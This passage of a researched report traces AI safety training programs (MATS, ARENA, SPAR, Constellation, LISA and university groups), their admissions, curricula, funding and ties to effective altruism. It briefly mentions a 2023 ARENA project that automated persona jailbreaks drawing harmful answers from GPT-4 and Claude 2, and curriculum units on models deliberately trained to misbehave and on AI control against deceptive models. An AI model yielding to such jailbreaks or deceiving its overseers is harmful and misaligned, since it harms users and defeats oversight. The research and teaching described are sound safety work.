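| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 429 | About 2,200 |
| Fellows | 63 | 120 planned |
| Mentors | 20 to 23 | 100 |
| Main program | About 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Stipend | $4,800 a month | $15,000 in total |
| Extension | Under 4 months | 6 to 12 months |
| First review of applications | Individual mentors | Central review |

The last row shows a change in the mentor-led design. Until recently, each mentor or team read its own applications. With five times as many to read, MATS used a language model to screen them and to score applicants on research, technical and personal skills. Mentors reviewed only about half of the applicants, though they still made the final choice. MATS forbids applicants to write their answers with a language model unless the instructions allow it.

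Applicants who reached that stage could rank the mentor streams they wanted. Of the 108 people who had accepted a place by early May, 37% were going to their first-choice stream, according to *Stream–applicant matching*, part of the same admissions analysis.

The biggest employers now play an important part in the program. In summer 2026 one group of mentors, the "megastream", shared a single application. Its fellows began with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organizations described projects they wanted help with. Fellows then had about a week to try out ideas before giving their preferences. By autumn MATS was calling the megastream the Anthropic stream. Hubinger, once the only MATS mentor, now works at Anthropic and was one of the researchers who might supervise a project.

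MATS added a third annual cohort in 2026. The autumn program, scheduled from September 28 to December 4, had seven tracks, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. Fellows could work on experiments, theory, forecasting, policy or computer security, and for the first time on biosecurity or founding new organizations. From January 2027, MATS will pay fellows $6,400 a month. By MATS's own conversion, that equals $40 an hour, the rate it stopped paying in 2023. Fellows will also get housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 a month for computing.

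MATS no longer requires applicants to have experience in AI safety, but it advises that they should already be familiar with the ways AI could cause harm and should want to reduce catastrophic risk, as opposed to wanting "just a general career in AI". It suggests BlueDot for reading, ARENA or SPAR for practice, and 80,000 Hours for career advice. Someone from an ordinary machine learning job who follows this advice will have encountered several organizations with roots in effective altruism before applying.

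### What happened to the alumni

In 2024 MATS surveyed participants in its first four cohorts, which ran from Winter 2021-22 to Summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. One respondent (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable, and two more people in such jobs replied too late to be counted.

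People who had left the field had less reason to reply to the survey. The 78% represents 56 respondents, while roughly 157 people had completed the program. If none of the people who didn't reply worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. The real figure is probably well inside that range, but the survey alone isn't enough to narrow it down.

"Independent research" is also a loose category that could include both someone with a year's grant and a paper in progress and someone between jobs who was still writing. One respondent had applied for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. About two-thirds of respondents had published alignment research during or after MATS, most often as a post on LessWrong.

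Most comments were favorable. One person wrote that nothing had mattered more in their life than MATS except reading "the sequences", Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. Another felt "much more 'in the alignment world'" than they would have without MATS. But one respondent came away feeling they had no place in that world, and another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job.

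A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. *Where do MATS alumni go?* covers the 106 who could be matched to later cohorts. Its table shows that at least 83% of respondents from every cohort reported working for an AI safety organization, but the written summary below the table gives an inconsistent range of 50% to 80% or more. The analysis treats the results as an upper bound because successful graduates are more likely to respond.

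The benefit of MATS that people in that survey mentioned most was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, but a stronger résumé had 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. Together, recognition and contacts were mentioned more often than training. This would help explain why someone who could already do the research might still want a place, especially someone from outside the community who knew nobody in it.

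By August 2026 MATS had 631 alumni and reported that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. In January it had reported 80% for those who graduated before 2025. The difference could reflect recent graduates still looking for work. The newer figure covers many more people than the 2024 survey, but MATS published it in a call for applications without explaining how it traced them or what it counted as safety work. Like BlueDot's 25%, it probably includes people who were heading for the field anyway.

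## MLAB, ARENA and other engineering bootcamps

MATS sends applicants who need practice to ARENA, the London bootcamp where Ruth learned to write machine learning code. ARENA grew out of the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which Redwood Research ran in Berkeley in 2022. Redwood, a nonprofit that does technical alignment research, wanted more people who could build neural networks and analyze their inner workings.

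### What Redwood wanted from MLAB

The first MLAB lasted three weeks in January 2022 and had 28 participants. Redwood Research organized it with Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. Redwood planned a second for that August and expected to have room for about 40 people. In its call for applicants, Redwood said it wanted to teach people interested in alignment the machine learning skills that it thought mattered most for reducing existential risk.

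Redwood was also looking for staff. It hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first MLAB, and made an offer to a fourth participant, who took "a non-alignment EA job" instead. About two-thirds of the participants were students who couldn't start work right away, which left nine or ten who could. If all four offers went to those nine or ten, Redwood tried to hire nearly half of them.

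In the call, Redwood also told potential teaching assistants that they could "movement-build by teaching others" and get to know alignment researchers in the Bay Area. Participants worked at Constellation, a shared office for longtermist projects, and could have lunch with people from the other organizations there.

People with other career plans could apply, but Redwood warned that it would strongly favor those who wanted to work on "AI alignment or other parts of effective altruism". Few programs have put a preference for effective altruists in writing. The wording also treats alignment as a part of effective altruism, which is direct evidence that the organizers saw MLAB as belonging to the movement.

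Participants needed to be strong programmers with about a year of university mathematics. They programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, and also had lectures and readings. They wrote small pieces of code in a carefully planned order, rather than reading papers or trying to reproduce a whole study. One organizer, who had enjoyed an ordinary programming bootcamp, believed people learned much faster this way because they got feedback sooner.

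Redwood didn't publish the teaching material. Several readers of the call asked for it, including one who was thinking of running an unofficial MLAB in Finland.

### How the material passed to ARENA

Callum McDougall founded ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. Its second round, ARENA 2.0, ran for six weeks in May and June 2023 in a London office shared with SERI MATS. O'Rourke and McDougall wrote afterward that they had built the curriculum from MLAB, from an online deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton, and from feedback on the first ARENA, which had also borrowed heavily from MLAB and Hilton's curriculum.

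ARENA kept MLAB's pair programming and reliance on exercises. In its call for the 2023 round, ARENA described itself as comparable to MLAB but longer, with more time for open-ended projects. It also made its exercises public because, according to its self-study page, it had far more applicants than places. By the time of O'Rourke and McDougall's report, more than 300 people had joined a Slack group for studying the exercises. Six of the 15 people Neel Nanda was training for MATS ranked the exercises among their three most helpful resources.

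O'Rourke and McDougall were more cautious about some subjects they hadn't yet covered. They wanted to consult experts first, and they worried that good public teaching material might also help people make AI more capable.

ARENA participants in 2023 liked the interpretability chapter best and gave it a median of 9 out of 10 for structure. The reinforcement learning chapter got 6, and one on training large models across many processors got 5. Some participants complained that they had relied on ready-made software, which hid the details they had come to learn. O'Rourke and McDougall decided to break up the chapter on large models and have participants write more of the code themselves. For ARENA 4.0, in autumn 2024, a new team led by Chloe Li added a week on testing language models because they knew of no good teaching material on safety tests.

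ARENA's goals also changed. In 2023, one of its three goals was to help participants form their own views of competing approaches to alignment, through reading groups, talks and conversation. O'Rourke and McDougall thought they had organized the reading groups and talks poorly and planned to improve them. By 2024, helping participants form their own views was no longer a separate goal. ARENA was judging itself on whether it found good participants, taught them machine learning, introduced them to the AI safety community and sped up their careers.

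The 2023 report also discusses whether "other EA groups" could run similar programs, which suggests that O'Rourke and McDougall thought of ARENA as an EA group. This, together with MLAB's influence, is enough for ARENA to pass the founder test, though its recent calls for applicants don't mention effective altruism.

### The curriculum in 2026

ARENA planned its ninth round, ARENA 9.0, for October 5 to November 6, 2026, with about 30 places. It pays for travel, housing and meals but no longer offers a stipend. On a typical day, participants attend a lecture at ten and then work in pairs until six, with teaching assistants available to help.

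The first week covers neural network fundamentals and is optional, but most people take it. Participants learn PyTorch, a widely used programming library for machine learning, and build networks that recognize images. They also write their own version of backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust each number in a network to reduce its errors. PyTorch would normally do this for them.

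The second week is about transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Participants build a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and learn to train it and generate text with it. One participant in the summer 2026 round felt they had "learned months of work in just a few hours" that day. The rest of the week mainly covers interpretability. Participants can also study "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can examine the result.

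In one interpretability exercise, participants reproduce a published study of how GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave the bag to". The sensible next word is "Mary". GPT-2 gives every possible next word a score, so participants can subtract the score for "John" from the score for "Mary" to measure how much higher "Mary" scores. They then change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer and the difference negative.

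Participants look for the parts of the network that produce this preference. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Participants run the changed sentence again, but replace one head's output with the output it gave for the original sentence, and let the rest of the calculation continue. If the preference shifts back toward "Mary", that head carries information about which name to choose. They repeat the test for every head and find that most make almost no difference. Of the few that matter, some detect that a name has appeared twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name into the answer.

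In the third week, participants study reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. They start with simple simulated environments and work up to the methods that companies use on language models, including learning from human feedback and rewarding a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct.

The fourth week covers model evaluation. Participants consider how a model might cause harm, then write a multiple-choice test for a worrying tendency, using a language model to produce many of the questions. They run the test with Inspect, free software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They also build agents, language models that can use tools and take several steps toward a goal. An optional part introduces AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its users.

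Participants spend the last week on a project of their own, usually reproducing or extending a research paper. In 2023 one project automated a method for getting language models to play characters who ignore safety rules. The method produced harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and a smaller open model.

### Ordinary engineering for people who care about safety

Most of the first three weeks would suit a new engineer at any company that trains language models. Even the exercise with Mary and John teaches a general method for finding out what each part of a network does. Safety researchers hope that similar methods will one day reveal whether a powerful model is deceiving people, but participants don't need to share that hope to do the exercise.

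A graduate made a similar point in *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, a day-by-day guide from mid-2025. The graduate wrote that, despite its name, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator taught almost nothing about aligning AI, apart from one stage of learning from human feedback. A reader replied that people were presumably expected to learn this first from courses like BlueDot's.

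ARENA has since filled part of the gap. After its winter 2026 round, it announced its largest ever curriculum expansion. McDougall wrote a new chapter on "alignment science", with exercises on why models misbehave and how to interpret their written reasoning, and the team added the material on AI control. Participants in the next round still asked for more on control and on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check.

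ARENA's content is further from its effective altruist origins than BlueDot's or MATS's. BlueDot participants read arguments about AI catastrophe and MATS fellows have had to write their own, but ARENA participants do much less of either. According to a former teaching assistant, the main exercise on how participants' work might reduce risk takes half a day.

ARENA gives much more weight to concern with safety when it selects applicants. Its first criterion is how likely they are to work on AI safety "rather than general AI development", and technical ability comes second. ARENA has to ask about motives because nearly everything it teaches could also be used by a company that wants to make AI more capable. For the same reason, it advertises mostly where people already know about AI safety, including the 80,000 Hours job board.

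In 2022, Redwood asked for people who wanted to work on alignment or something else in effective altruism. In 2026, ARENA asks for people who "genuinely care about AI safety" and have a good idea of how they might contribute. ARENA's requirement would exclude an effective altruist who wanted to work on malaria, but not someone who had never heard of effective altruism.

### Who attends, and what they do next

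The table covers the rounds with published results except ARENA 3.0, which had 11 participants in early 2024. The software engineer counts include people with more than one year of professional experience, or more than four years for ARENA 4.0. The PhD column includes current PhD students.

| Round | Applications | Participants | Software engineers | PhDs | Safety jobs confirmed by the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
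| 2.0 (May–June 2023) | Not given | At least 16 | Not given | Not given | 1 |
| 4.0 (Sept.–Oct. 2024) | About 350 | 33 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 5.0 (spring 2025) | About 330 | 28 | Not given | Not given | 8 |
| 6.0 (Sept.–Oct. 2025) | About 280 | 27 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 7.0 (Jan.–Feb. 2026) | About 370 | 29 | 7 | 7 | None reported |
| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 571 | 26 | 4 | 12 | 6 |

ARENA 8.0 was the most competitive and most academic round. ARENA says in one place that it accepted 30 people and in another that it accepted 35. The second figure fits better, since 27 people arrived and eight couldn't come. One of the 27 left partway through. ARENA accepted 5% or 6% of applicants, depending on which figure is correct.

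Only one of the 26 who finished was working as a software engineer when they arrived. Eight were doctoral students, and others had trained in fields such as epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Another eight were already doing AI safety work or had come from another fellowship, so for almost a third of the group ARENA was extra training rather than a way into the field. Earlier rounds were more mixed. ARENA's report on the autumn 2025 round describes participants aged 18 to 53, including an undergraduate and a former management consultant.

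These backgrounds show that many participants come from universities or software jobs, but not how they became interested in AI safety. A neuroscientist may have first heard of it from an EA group. ARENA listed one participant in the winter 2026 round as an effective altruism field-builder, but that was the person's occupation. The reports don't give the number of participants who consider themselves effective altruists.

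ARENA gets much better response rates than MATS did in its 2024 alumni survey. All 29 people in ARENA 7.0 and all 26 in ARENA 8.0 filled in the surveys at the start and end, though a few skipped individual questions. But ARENA asks about jobs on the last day, when few people have had time to find one. O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact the 2023 participants again after about six months, and a published follow-up of that kind would be more useful than anything in the later reports.

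The confirmed jobs are also weak evidence of what ARENA achieved. All six people with jobs at the end of ARENA 8.0 had received their offers before it started, and ARENA notes that the same was true of most of the eight in ARENA 5.0. Better evidence comes from participants whose job applications began because they attended: two in ARENA 8.0, one in 7.0 and at least two in 6.0. These numbers are small, but they were counted early, when most of the other participants were applying for safety jobs or planning to.

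Participants in ARENA 8.0 rated their ability in reinforcement learning at 3 out of 10 before the program and 6 after it. They guessed that learning the whole curriculum alone would have taken 9.6 weeks on average, about twice as long as the program. The time saved varied a lot by subject, and they thought they could have learned the week of material on evaluations by themselves in 1.3 weeks. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed.

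### Training or a line on a résumé

A former ARENA participant and teaching assistant, by then a research manager at MATS, argued in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that the program works mainly as a signal to other programs. Its exercises have correct answers and tests to check them, whereas researchers have to decide for themselves which experiment to run and whether to believe the result. The proposal was to replace the exercises with four one-week research projects and make the existing material a prerequisite for admission.

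The proposal's evidence was that many participants had done safety research before they came, and that at least four people from ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford, had gone on to selective fellowships, including one at MATS. The writer suspected that these four would have got in anyway. If ARBOx did help them, it was unclear what another three weeks in London would add.

James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, instead took the ARBOx results to mean that a structured course makes people better applicants. He also doubted that many would apply if they had to finish the material first, since people generally struggle to get through it alone. He said ARENA had looked at what happened to applicants close to the cutoff and found that attending made a difference. He hasn't published that analysis, and he conceded that the difference could come from having ARENA on a résumé.

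The comparison near the cutoff is the right kind of evidence, because people who just missed a place should be similar to those who just got one. But records of later jobs and fellowships can't show how much of the difference comes from skill and how much from reputation. ARENA could test skill directly by giving both groups the same research task a few months later and having someone who doesn't know who attended grade it.

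An organizer of ARBOx thought much of its value came from giving people confidence and a sense of direction. That might explain why a two-week program seemed to help them so much. Neither a skills test nor a list of employers would fully measure this benefit.

### ML4Good

ML4Good runs shorter camps for people at an earlier stage. It began in France with EffiSciences, a student-founded association. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who now leads the French AI safety center CeSIA, wrote the original curriculum. In 2023 ML4Good asked to use parts of ARENA's material, so some of what Redwood developed in Berkeley may have reached France through ARENA in London.

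ML4Good (2026) advertised four European camps for summer and autumn 2026, three in France and one in Britain. Each lasts eight days, and about 20 people live and study together. Teaching, rooms and meals are free, but participants usually pay for their own travel. An earlier listing, *Spring '26 bootcamps*, also included camps in Germany, South Africa and Canada.

Two of the four camps are for people with some technical background. The other two cover governance and strategy, and ML4Good also recommends them to people interested in operations, media or field-building. ML4Good looks for applicants who have taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or events at a university group, and want to move on to a fellowship, job or project. Eight days is too short to cover ARENA's curriculum, but taking eight days off work is much easier than taking five weeks.

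*Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May* describes how an Indian project manager living in Germany, with no background in machine learning, came to attend the camp. The participant first saw AI governance as a possible career in the 80,000 Hours book, then found the camp on the 80,000 Hours job board. ML4Good also held an alumni meetup at the 2026 effective altruism conference in London.

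ML4Good says some of its alumni have gone on to UK AISI, the European Commission and MATS, among others. Its calls for applicants don't give the number, so the list doesn't show how likely a graduate is to do the same.

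## University groups and the fellowships that grew from them

ML4Good came out of a French student association. Pivotal in London and ERA in Cambridge, two research fellowships about as long as MATS, also began in local groups. Like SERI at Stanford, both groups called themselves existential risk initiatives. Their fellows could originally study several kinds of catastrophe.

### Pivotal and ERA

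A former director of Effective Altruism Switzerland started the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI). The EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* describes it as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland. The 2024 fellowship was its fourth, so the first was in 2021 if CHERI held one a year. For summer 2023, CHERI (2023) advertised eight weeks of research in Geneva on global catastrophic risks. It especially wanted people interested in governance because it had good contacts at policy organizations.

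The next year CHERI moved the fellowship to London and renamed itself Pivotal Research. The fellowship offered nine weeks of full-time work on technical AI safety, AI governance or biosecurity (Pivotal Research, 2024). By 2025 Pivotal was running more than one round a year. Tilman, who posts Pivotal's announcements on the EA Forum, now describes the fellowship as "mentored AI safety research". Pivotal has also set up a separate Frontier Biodefense Fellowship.

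The Cambridge fellowship changed in much the same way. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which Dewi Erwan advised on biosecurity, dates from 2021. In 2023 its fellowship became a separate nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). Fellows in the early summers worked on AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war, and there were soon more than 60 of them. ERA (2026) advertised a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge for January to March 2027, with tracks in AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety. Climate change and nuclear war are no longer included, while biosecurity continued in summer 2026 as a separate fellowship on its overlap with AI.

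Open Philanthropy funded both fellowships when they still had their old names. It gave CHERI $286,500 in two grants, and its *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* mentions a first grant for the Cambridge program in March 2022.

### How the student groups began

Many of the best-known AI safety student groups date from 2022. In *The Tree of Life*, Mukobi explained why Stanford's group split from Stanford Effective Altruism, which had been holding more and more events on AI. When Stanford Effective Altruism advertised an AI speaker by email, students the organizers had never met came to its dinners. Some of them had heard of the group's introductory EA seminar and decided not to apply. Meanwhile, some existing members felt the group had no room left for other causes.

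That spring the organizers moved the AI events to a new group, Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA). Mukobi argued that people could work on alignment without "an EA mindset", and that some suitable students disliked parts of effective altruism. He planned to recruit widely, put everyone through a reading group, and then meet the most promising students regularly one-to-one until they found jobs in the field. He estimated that an organizer working ten hours a week could look after 16 students in reading groups and five in one-to-one meetings. He hoped to attach SAIA to SERI or to the Stanford Center for AI Safety, partly to borrow their reputations.

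Mukobi himself came to AI safety through effective altruism. According to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), he was mainly concerned about animal welfare when he joined Stanford Effective Altruism, and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. His email inviting Stanford students to SAIA's first seminar did not mention effective altruism or longtermism. About 100 students had completed SAIA's discussion courses by July 2023. Stanford Effective Altruism says it sometimes works with SAIA on events.

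The Harvard AI Safety Team started separately. Its founders knew that others at the university were already promoting effective altruism and the study of existential risk, and they wanted a group for AI safety alone, which people could join for different reasons. But it followed a semester of outreach on existential risk, with dinners, reading groups and free copies of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on the subject. The founders then wrote individually to people they knew were interested, and nearly all of them joined. They gave much of the credit to the earlier outreach, which had already reached many of the group's first members.

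MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) also began in 2022. That fall, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MAIA went from about 15 students reading papers together to running an introductory course with more than 230 applicants. They enrolled about 130, of whom about 60 were still attending near the end of the semester. The organizers advertised on the mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem. They later regretted leaving the interpretability readings, which many participants liked best, until the seventh and eighth weeks, after many people had left.

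The origins of some other groups are harder to establish. The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) started its reading group in fall 2022 and doesn't mention a parent EA group in its account of that academic year. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2023) dates its founding to September 2022. The hub used the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, which came from EA Cambridge, but groups everywhere were using that curriculum, so this doesn't show that the hub split from EA Cambridge. In 2022, Gaurav Sett founded a group at Georgia Tech whose introductory program now has more than 70 students each semester.

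### A semester at MIT

Students had until September 23, 2026, to apply for MAIA's fall introductory reading group, which began the following week. MAIA's *Get Involved* describes eight weekly meetings in sections of about ten people, with two facilitators, a free dinner, and no work between meetings. The Harvard founders introduced a similar arrangement in 2022, with members reading in silence for about half of each meeting. This ensured that everyone had done the reading, which the organizers thought improved the discussions.

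The summer 2026 course started with forecasts of AI progress, then covered how models misbehave, research on preventing this, and governance, including liability law and American export controls. The last week was about careers. MAIA's sister group at Harvard, now the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), runs a separate eight-week course on policy. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* leaves out governance and often uses research papers.

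People who finish the introductory course can apply to join MAIA. Members get a 24-hour office, computing resources and weekly research discussions. MAIA and AISST also hold a joint weekend retreat every semester, where students meet outside researchers. Between semesters, MAIA and its parent organization, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, run a bootcamp that uses ARENA's curriculum. AISST has about 95 members, and MAIA counts more than 300 active members.

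The Harvard and MIT organizers adapted their first course from Ngo's curriculum for EA Cambridge. A student could take both the course and the bootcamp without learning that either had roots in effective altruism.

### SPAR

Ruth did her remote project through SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. Participants spend three months on a project with a mentor, usually for 5 to 20 hours a week, so they can fit it around a degree or a job. Some projects require particular skills, but SPAR doesn't require research experience.

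SAIA had run a program with almost the same name, and BASIS borrowed heavily from it. BASIS's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC* (2023) describes the first Berkeley round, held that spring, in which 12 researchers mentored 38 participants. Berkeley students could earn research credit through Stuart Russell, a computer science professor who advised the group. Those new to AI safety also had to take a course that BASIS members taught.

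Mentors chose their own participants, as at MATS, but BASIS was willing to accept less experienced mentors, including graduate students. Several mentors were SERI MATS scholars. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, soon moved to Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for deception. BASIS left the mentors largely alone, which saved time but made it harder to notice when a project was going wrong. The program had no funding. The organizers didn't apply for any because they had heard that similar student programs couldn't get it.

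Student groups at Berkeley, Stanford and Georgia Tech ran the next round together. By the following summer a small team outside the groups had taken over, and SPAR (2024) was inviting people who weren't university students. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, including some on biosecurity for the first time. The mentors came from companies such as Google DeepMind, universities including Oxford and MIT, and UK AISI.

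A later round of SPAR in 2026 received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that now runs the program, expected to accept well over 500 people. Accepting 500 would mean taking about one applicant in 12, compared with 38 of 96 in the first Berkeley round. Kairos thought many of the additional applications were weaker, though the number of strong ones had also grown.

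### Kairos and the support of student groups

Kairos started in mid-2024. It took on SPAR and a mentoring program for people who run university AI safety groups. According to Kairos's launch announcement, the mentoring program had recently separated from the Centre for Effective Altruism. On the EA Forum, co-founder Topaz lists several EA conferences and local meetings, career coaching from 80,000 Hours, and the online course that became BlueDot's. Kairos therefore passes the founder test fairly clearly, although its programs are about AI safety, not effective altruism.

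In 2025 Open Philanthropy handed the funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos, which it thought could support organizers more actively. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos offered each group $500 to start with, then a larger budget that the organizers would draw up with a mentor. EA groups had to apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism instead. AI safety and EA groups could previously both get funding from Open Philanthropy, but now a student starting a group had to decide which kind it was before asking for money.

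Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. With $50 million from Coefficient Giving, Kairos plans to expand it further. Kairos also funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which found that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety group. At universities without a group, the initiative looks for capable students, tries to persuade them to start one, and offers to do some of the early organizing. Future groups may therefore look like independent student clubs even though a field-building organization proposed them.

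Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff checked each result. Kairos believes it deserves most of the credit for a large share of these careers, partly because many of the people had attended no other AI safety program. Some of them might have found such jobs anyway, and the same caveat applies to BlueDot's and MATS's figures.

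### University routes and effective altruist routes

MAIA is an officially recognized MIT student club whose faculty adviser is the physicist Max Tegmark. It also gets money from Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) records a single grant of $1.17 million for the running costs of the MIT and Harvard groups. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the former president of Stanford Effective Altruism, was one of the two organizers of the groups' retreats in fall 2022, and the guests included Open Philanthropy staff.

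Suppose a student joined that semester because an email made interpretability sound interesting. If a later MATS application asked how the student first heard about AI safety, "a university club" and "an EA-funded program" would both be truthful answers. If MATS recorded only one, it would lose half of the information.

The overlap continues after graduation. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists a co-leader of MAIA and the head of policy research at AISST, both university groups, in one cohort. ERA's fellowship began in an existential risk initiative.

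Joining such a group doesn't make someone an effective altruist, though. An organizer at the University of Southern California, commenting on the Harvard and MIT report, wrote that many members there still weren't convinced that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that they liked the coding assignments best.

The Seeding Initiative cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. The survey is good evidence that student groups matter, but it doesn't show whether they mattered independently of EA. Most AI safety groups were only about a year old at the time, so many respondents had probably belonged to another kind of group, most likely an EA group.

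Some people train in ordinary academic settings. Barak (2025) taught a graduate course on AI alignment and safety at Harvard, with proofs, probability and basic machine learning as prerequisites. At Stanford, Paul Edwards expected a postdoctoral fellow to teach a similar course in the computer science department. He stressed that it would be "a regular Stanford class", unlike the seminar that SAIA's students led. That seminar also counted for credit, so credit alone doesn't show that a course came from the faculty.

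Laboratories and doctoral programs are clearer cases. Three mentors in the first Berkeley round of SPAR came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research center. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists Lennart Wachowiak, who was finishing a PhD at a center for safe and trusted AI run by King's College London and Imperial College. Another fellow, Kyungeun Lim, had a physics PhD and worked on dark matter and neutrinos before moving to machine learning jobs in industry.

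Like ARENA's participants, these people could still have encountered the subject through effective altruism. For example, a Harvard graduate student could have attended Barak's course and an AISST reading group in the same week.

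## Constellation and LISA: the offices that host fellows

Full-time programs such as MATS, ARENA and Pivotal need desks for weeks at a time. Several have used offices shared with organizations their participants might want to join. The best known are Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA).

If LISA hosted the ARENA round that Ruth attended, she could have eaten lunch with someone from Apollo Research, heard about a job before Apollo advertised it, and already been known there when she applied. She could also have gone to talks by visiting researchers, who have included Stuart Russell. She would have missed this if she had worked through ARENA's exercises at home.

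Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* that people who work alone get less done and struggle to find co-founders or first employees. They wrote that a researcher in an ordinary rented office can't easily find someone to spend ten minutes criticizing a new idea. They were most concerned about people who had finished a program like MATS and couldn't get a job because there were too few openings. A desk among other researchers would let these people keep working in the meantime.

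### Constellation and Redwood

Constellation began under Redwood Research, which ran it alongside MLAB, and is now an independent nonprofit. Nate Thomas co-founded Redwood and led it for two years before becoming Constellation's chief executive, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. Thomas has since left that post, and The Org's *Nate Thomas* lists Thomas's current role as founder and adviser.

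Constellation occupies four floors of an office building in downtown Berkeley, according to its job advertisement *Site Operations Lead*. In another advertisement, *Program Manager, Community*, it said that more than 100 people from dozens of organizations used the office each week. It now tells Astra applicants that they will have access to more than 300 weekly visitors. But it still promises visiting fellows "over 100 researchers", so the larger number may include people who come only for meals or events.

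Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 406* describes Constellation as hosting much of the Bay Area's AI safety ecosystem. METR started there under its earlier name, ARC Evals, and Open Philanthropy staff have also worked there. On its home page, Constellation quotes praise from a Redwood researcher and the heads of two forecasting groups, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project. It also says some papers exist only because their authors met at the office.

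### Astra and the visiting researchers

In late 2023 Constellation opened applications for two programs, with about 20 places in each. The Astra Fellowship, which ran from January 8 to April 1, 2024, was for people who wanted to do research under an experienced adviser. The Visiting Researcher Program, which ended a month earlier, was for people who wanted to continue their own research in Berkeley.

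Constellation paid for housing and travel in both programs. It also recommended its accepted Astra applicants to AI Safety Support, the Australian charity that had paid MATS scholars. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellows*, the charity decided to give each of these applicants $15,000 for ten weeks of research.

Astra started on the same day as MATS's winter program, and four researchers mentored in both: Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans. When a reader of the announcement asked how to choose, someone replied that only Astra had mentors in AI governance or from Open Philanthropy and ARC Evals. MATS had a larger cohort and a four-month extension. Constellation said the programs differed mainly in their advisers and their location. Both were in Berkeley, in separate buildings.

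Astra now lasts five months. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, fellows receive $8,400 a month, and those who run experiments get about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows meet a mentor weekly and can get help from a research manager. Constellation doesn't require experience in AI safety, but it looks for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Applicants to the strategy and governance stream should already know a lot about those risks.

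Five of the 11 mentors listed for the experimental stream work at Redwood. Three others work at Anthropic or OpenAI and take part through those companies' own fellowships, which Constellation helps to run. Coefficient Giving employs 13 of the 34 mentors in the strategy and governance stream. A fellow in that stream could spend five months working for someone at the grantmaker and then apply to it for a grant. This would give the fellow an advantage over an equally good applicant whom nobody there had met.

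Constellation says more than 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. If all of the roughly 20 places were filled, that is about 16 people. Some went straight to the organizations that had supervised them. Aryan Bhatt worked with Shlegeris as a fellow, joined Redwood, and now runs a team there. At Astra, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on what became *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They then helped found the AI Futures Project. All three former fellows are now Astra mentors.

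Constellation's program for visiting researchers has become the Visiting Fellowship, which takes new people every quarter for three to six months. It invites people who already work full-time on AI safety at nonprofits, universities, companies, think tanks or governments. Fellows get housing, travel and meals but normally no stipend. No activities are compulsory, but Constellation expects fellows to come in at least three days a week on average. Nobody can stay more than six months in any two years.

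### From a WeWork to LISA

Before LISA existed, ARENA and SERI MATS shared rented space at a WeWork in Moorgate, London. ARENA told applicants for the round that began there in May 2023 that sharing with MATS would help them discuss different approaches to safety and see what the work was like in practice.

LISA opened that September and was publicly announced in February 2024. Its six-person team included Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith of MATS. Its five-member advisory board included Callum McDougall of ARENA, Jamie Bernardi of BlueDot and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. According to Fox and colleagues, all 11 people contributed significantly to founding LISA, so it was largely founded by people from its tenant organizations. Like MATS, it passes the founder test because of Kidd.

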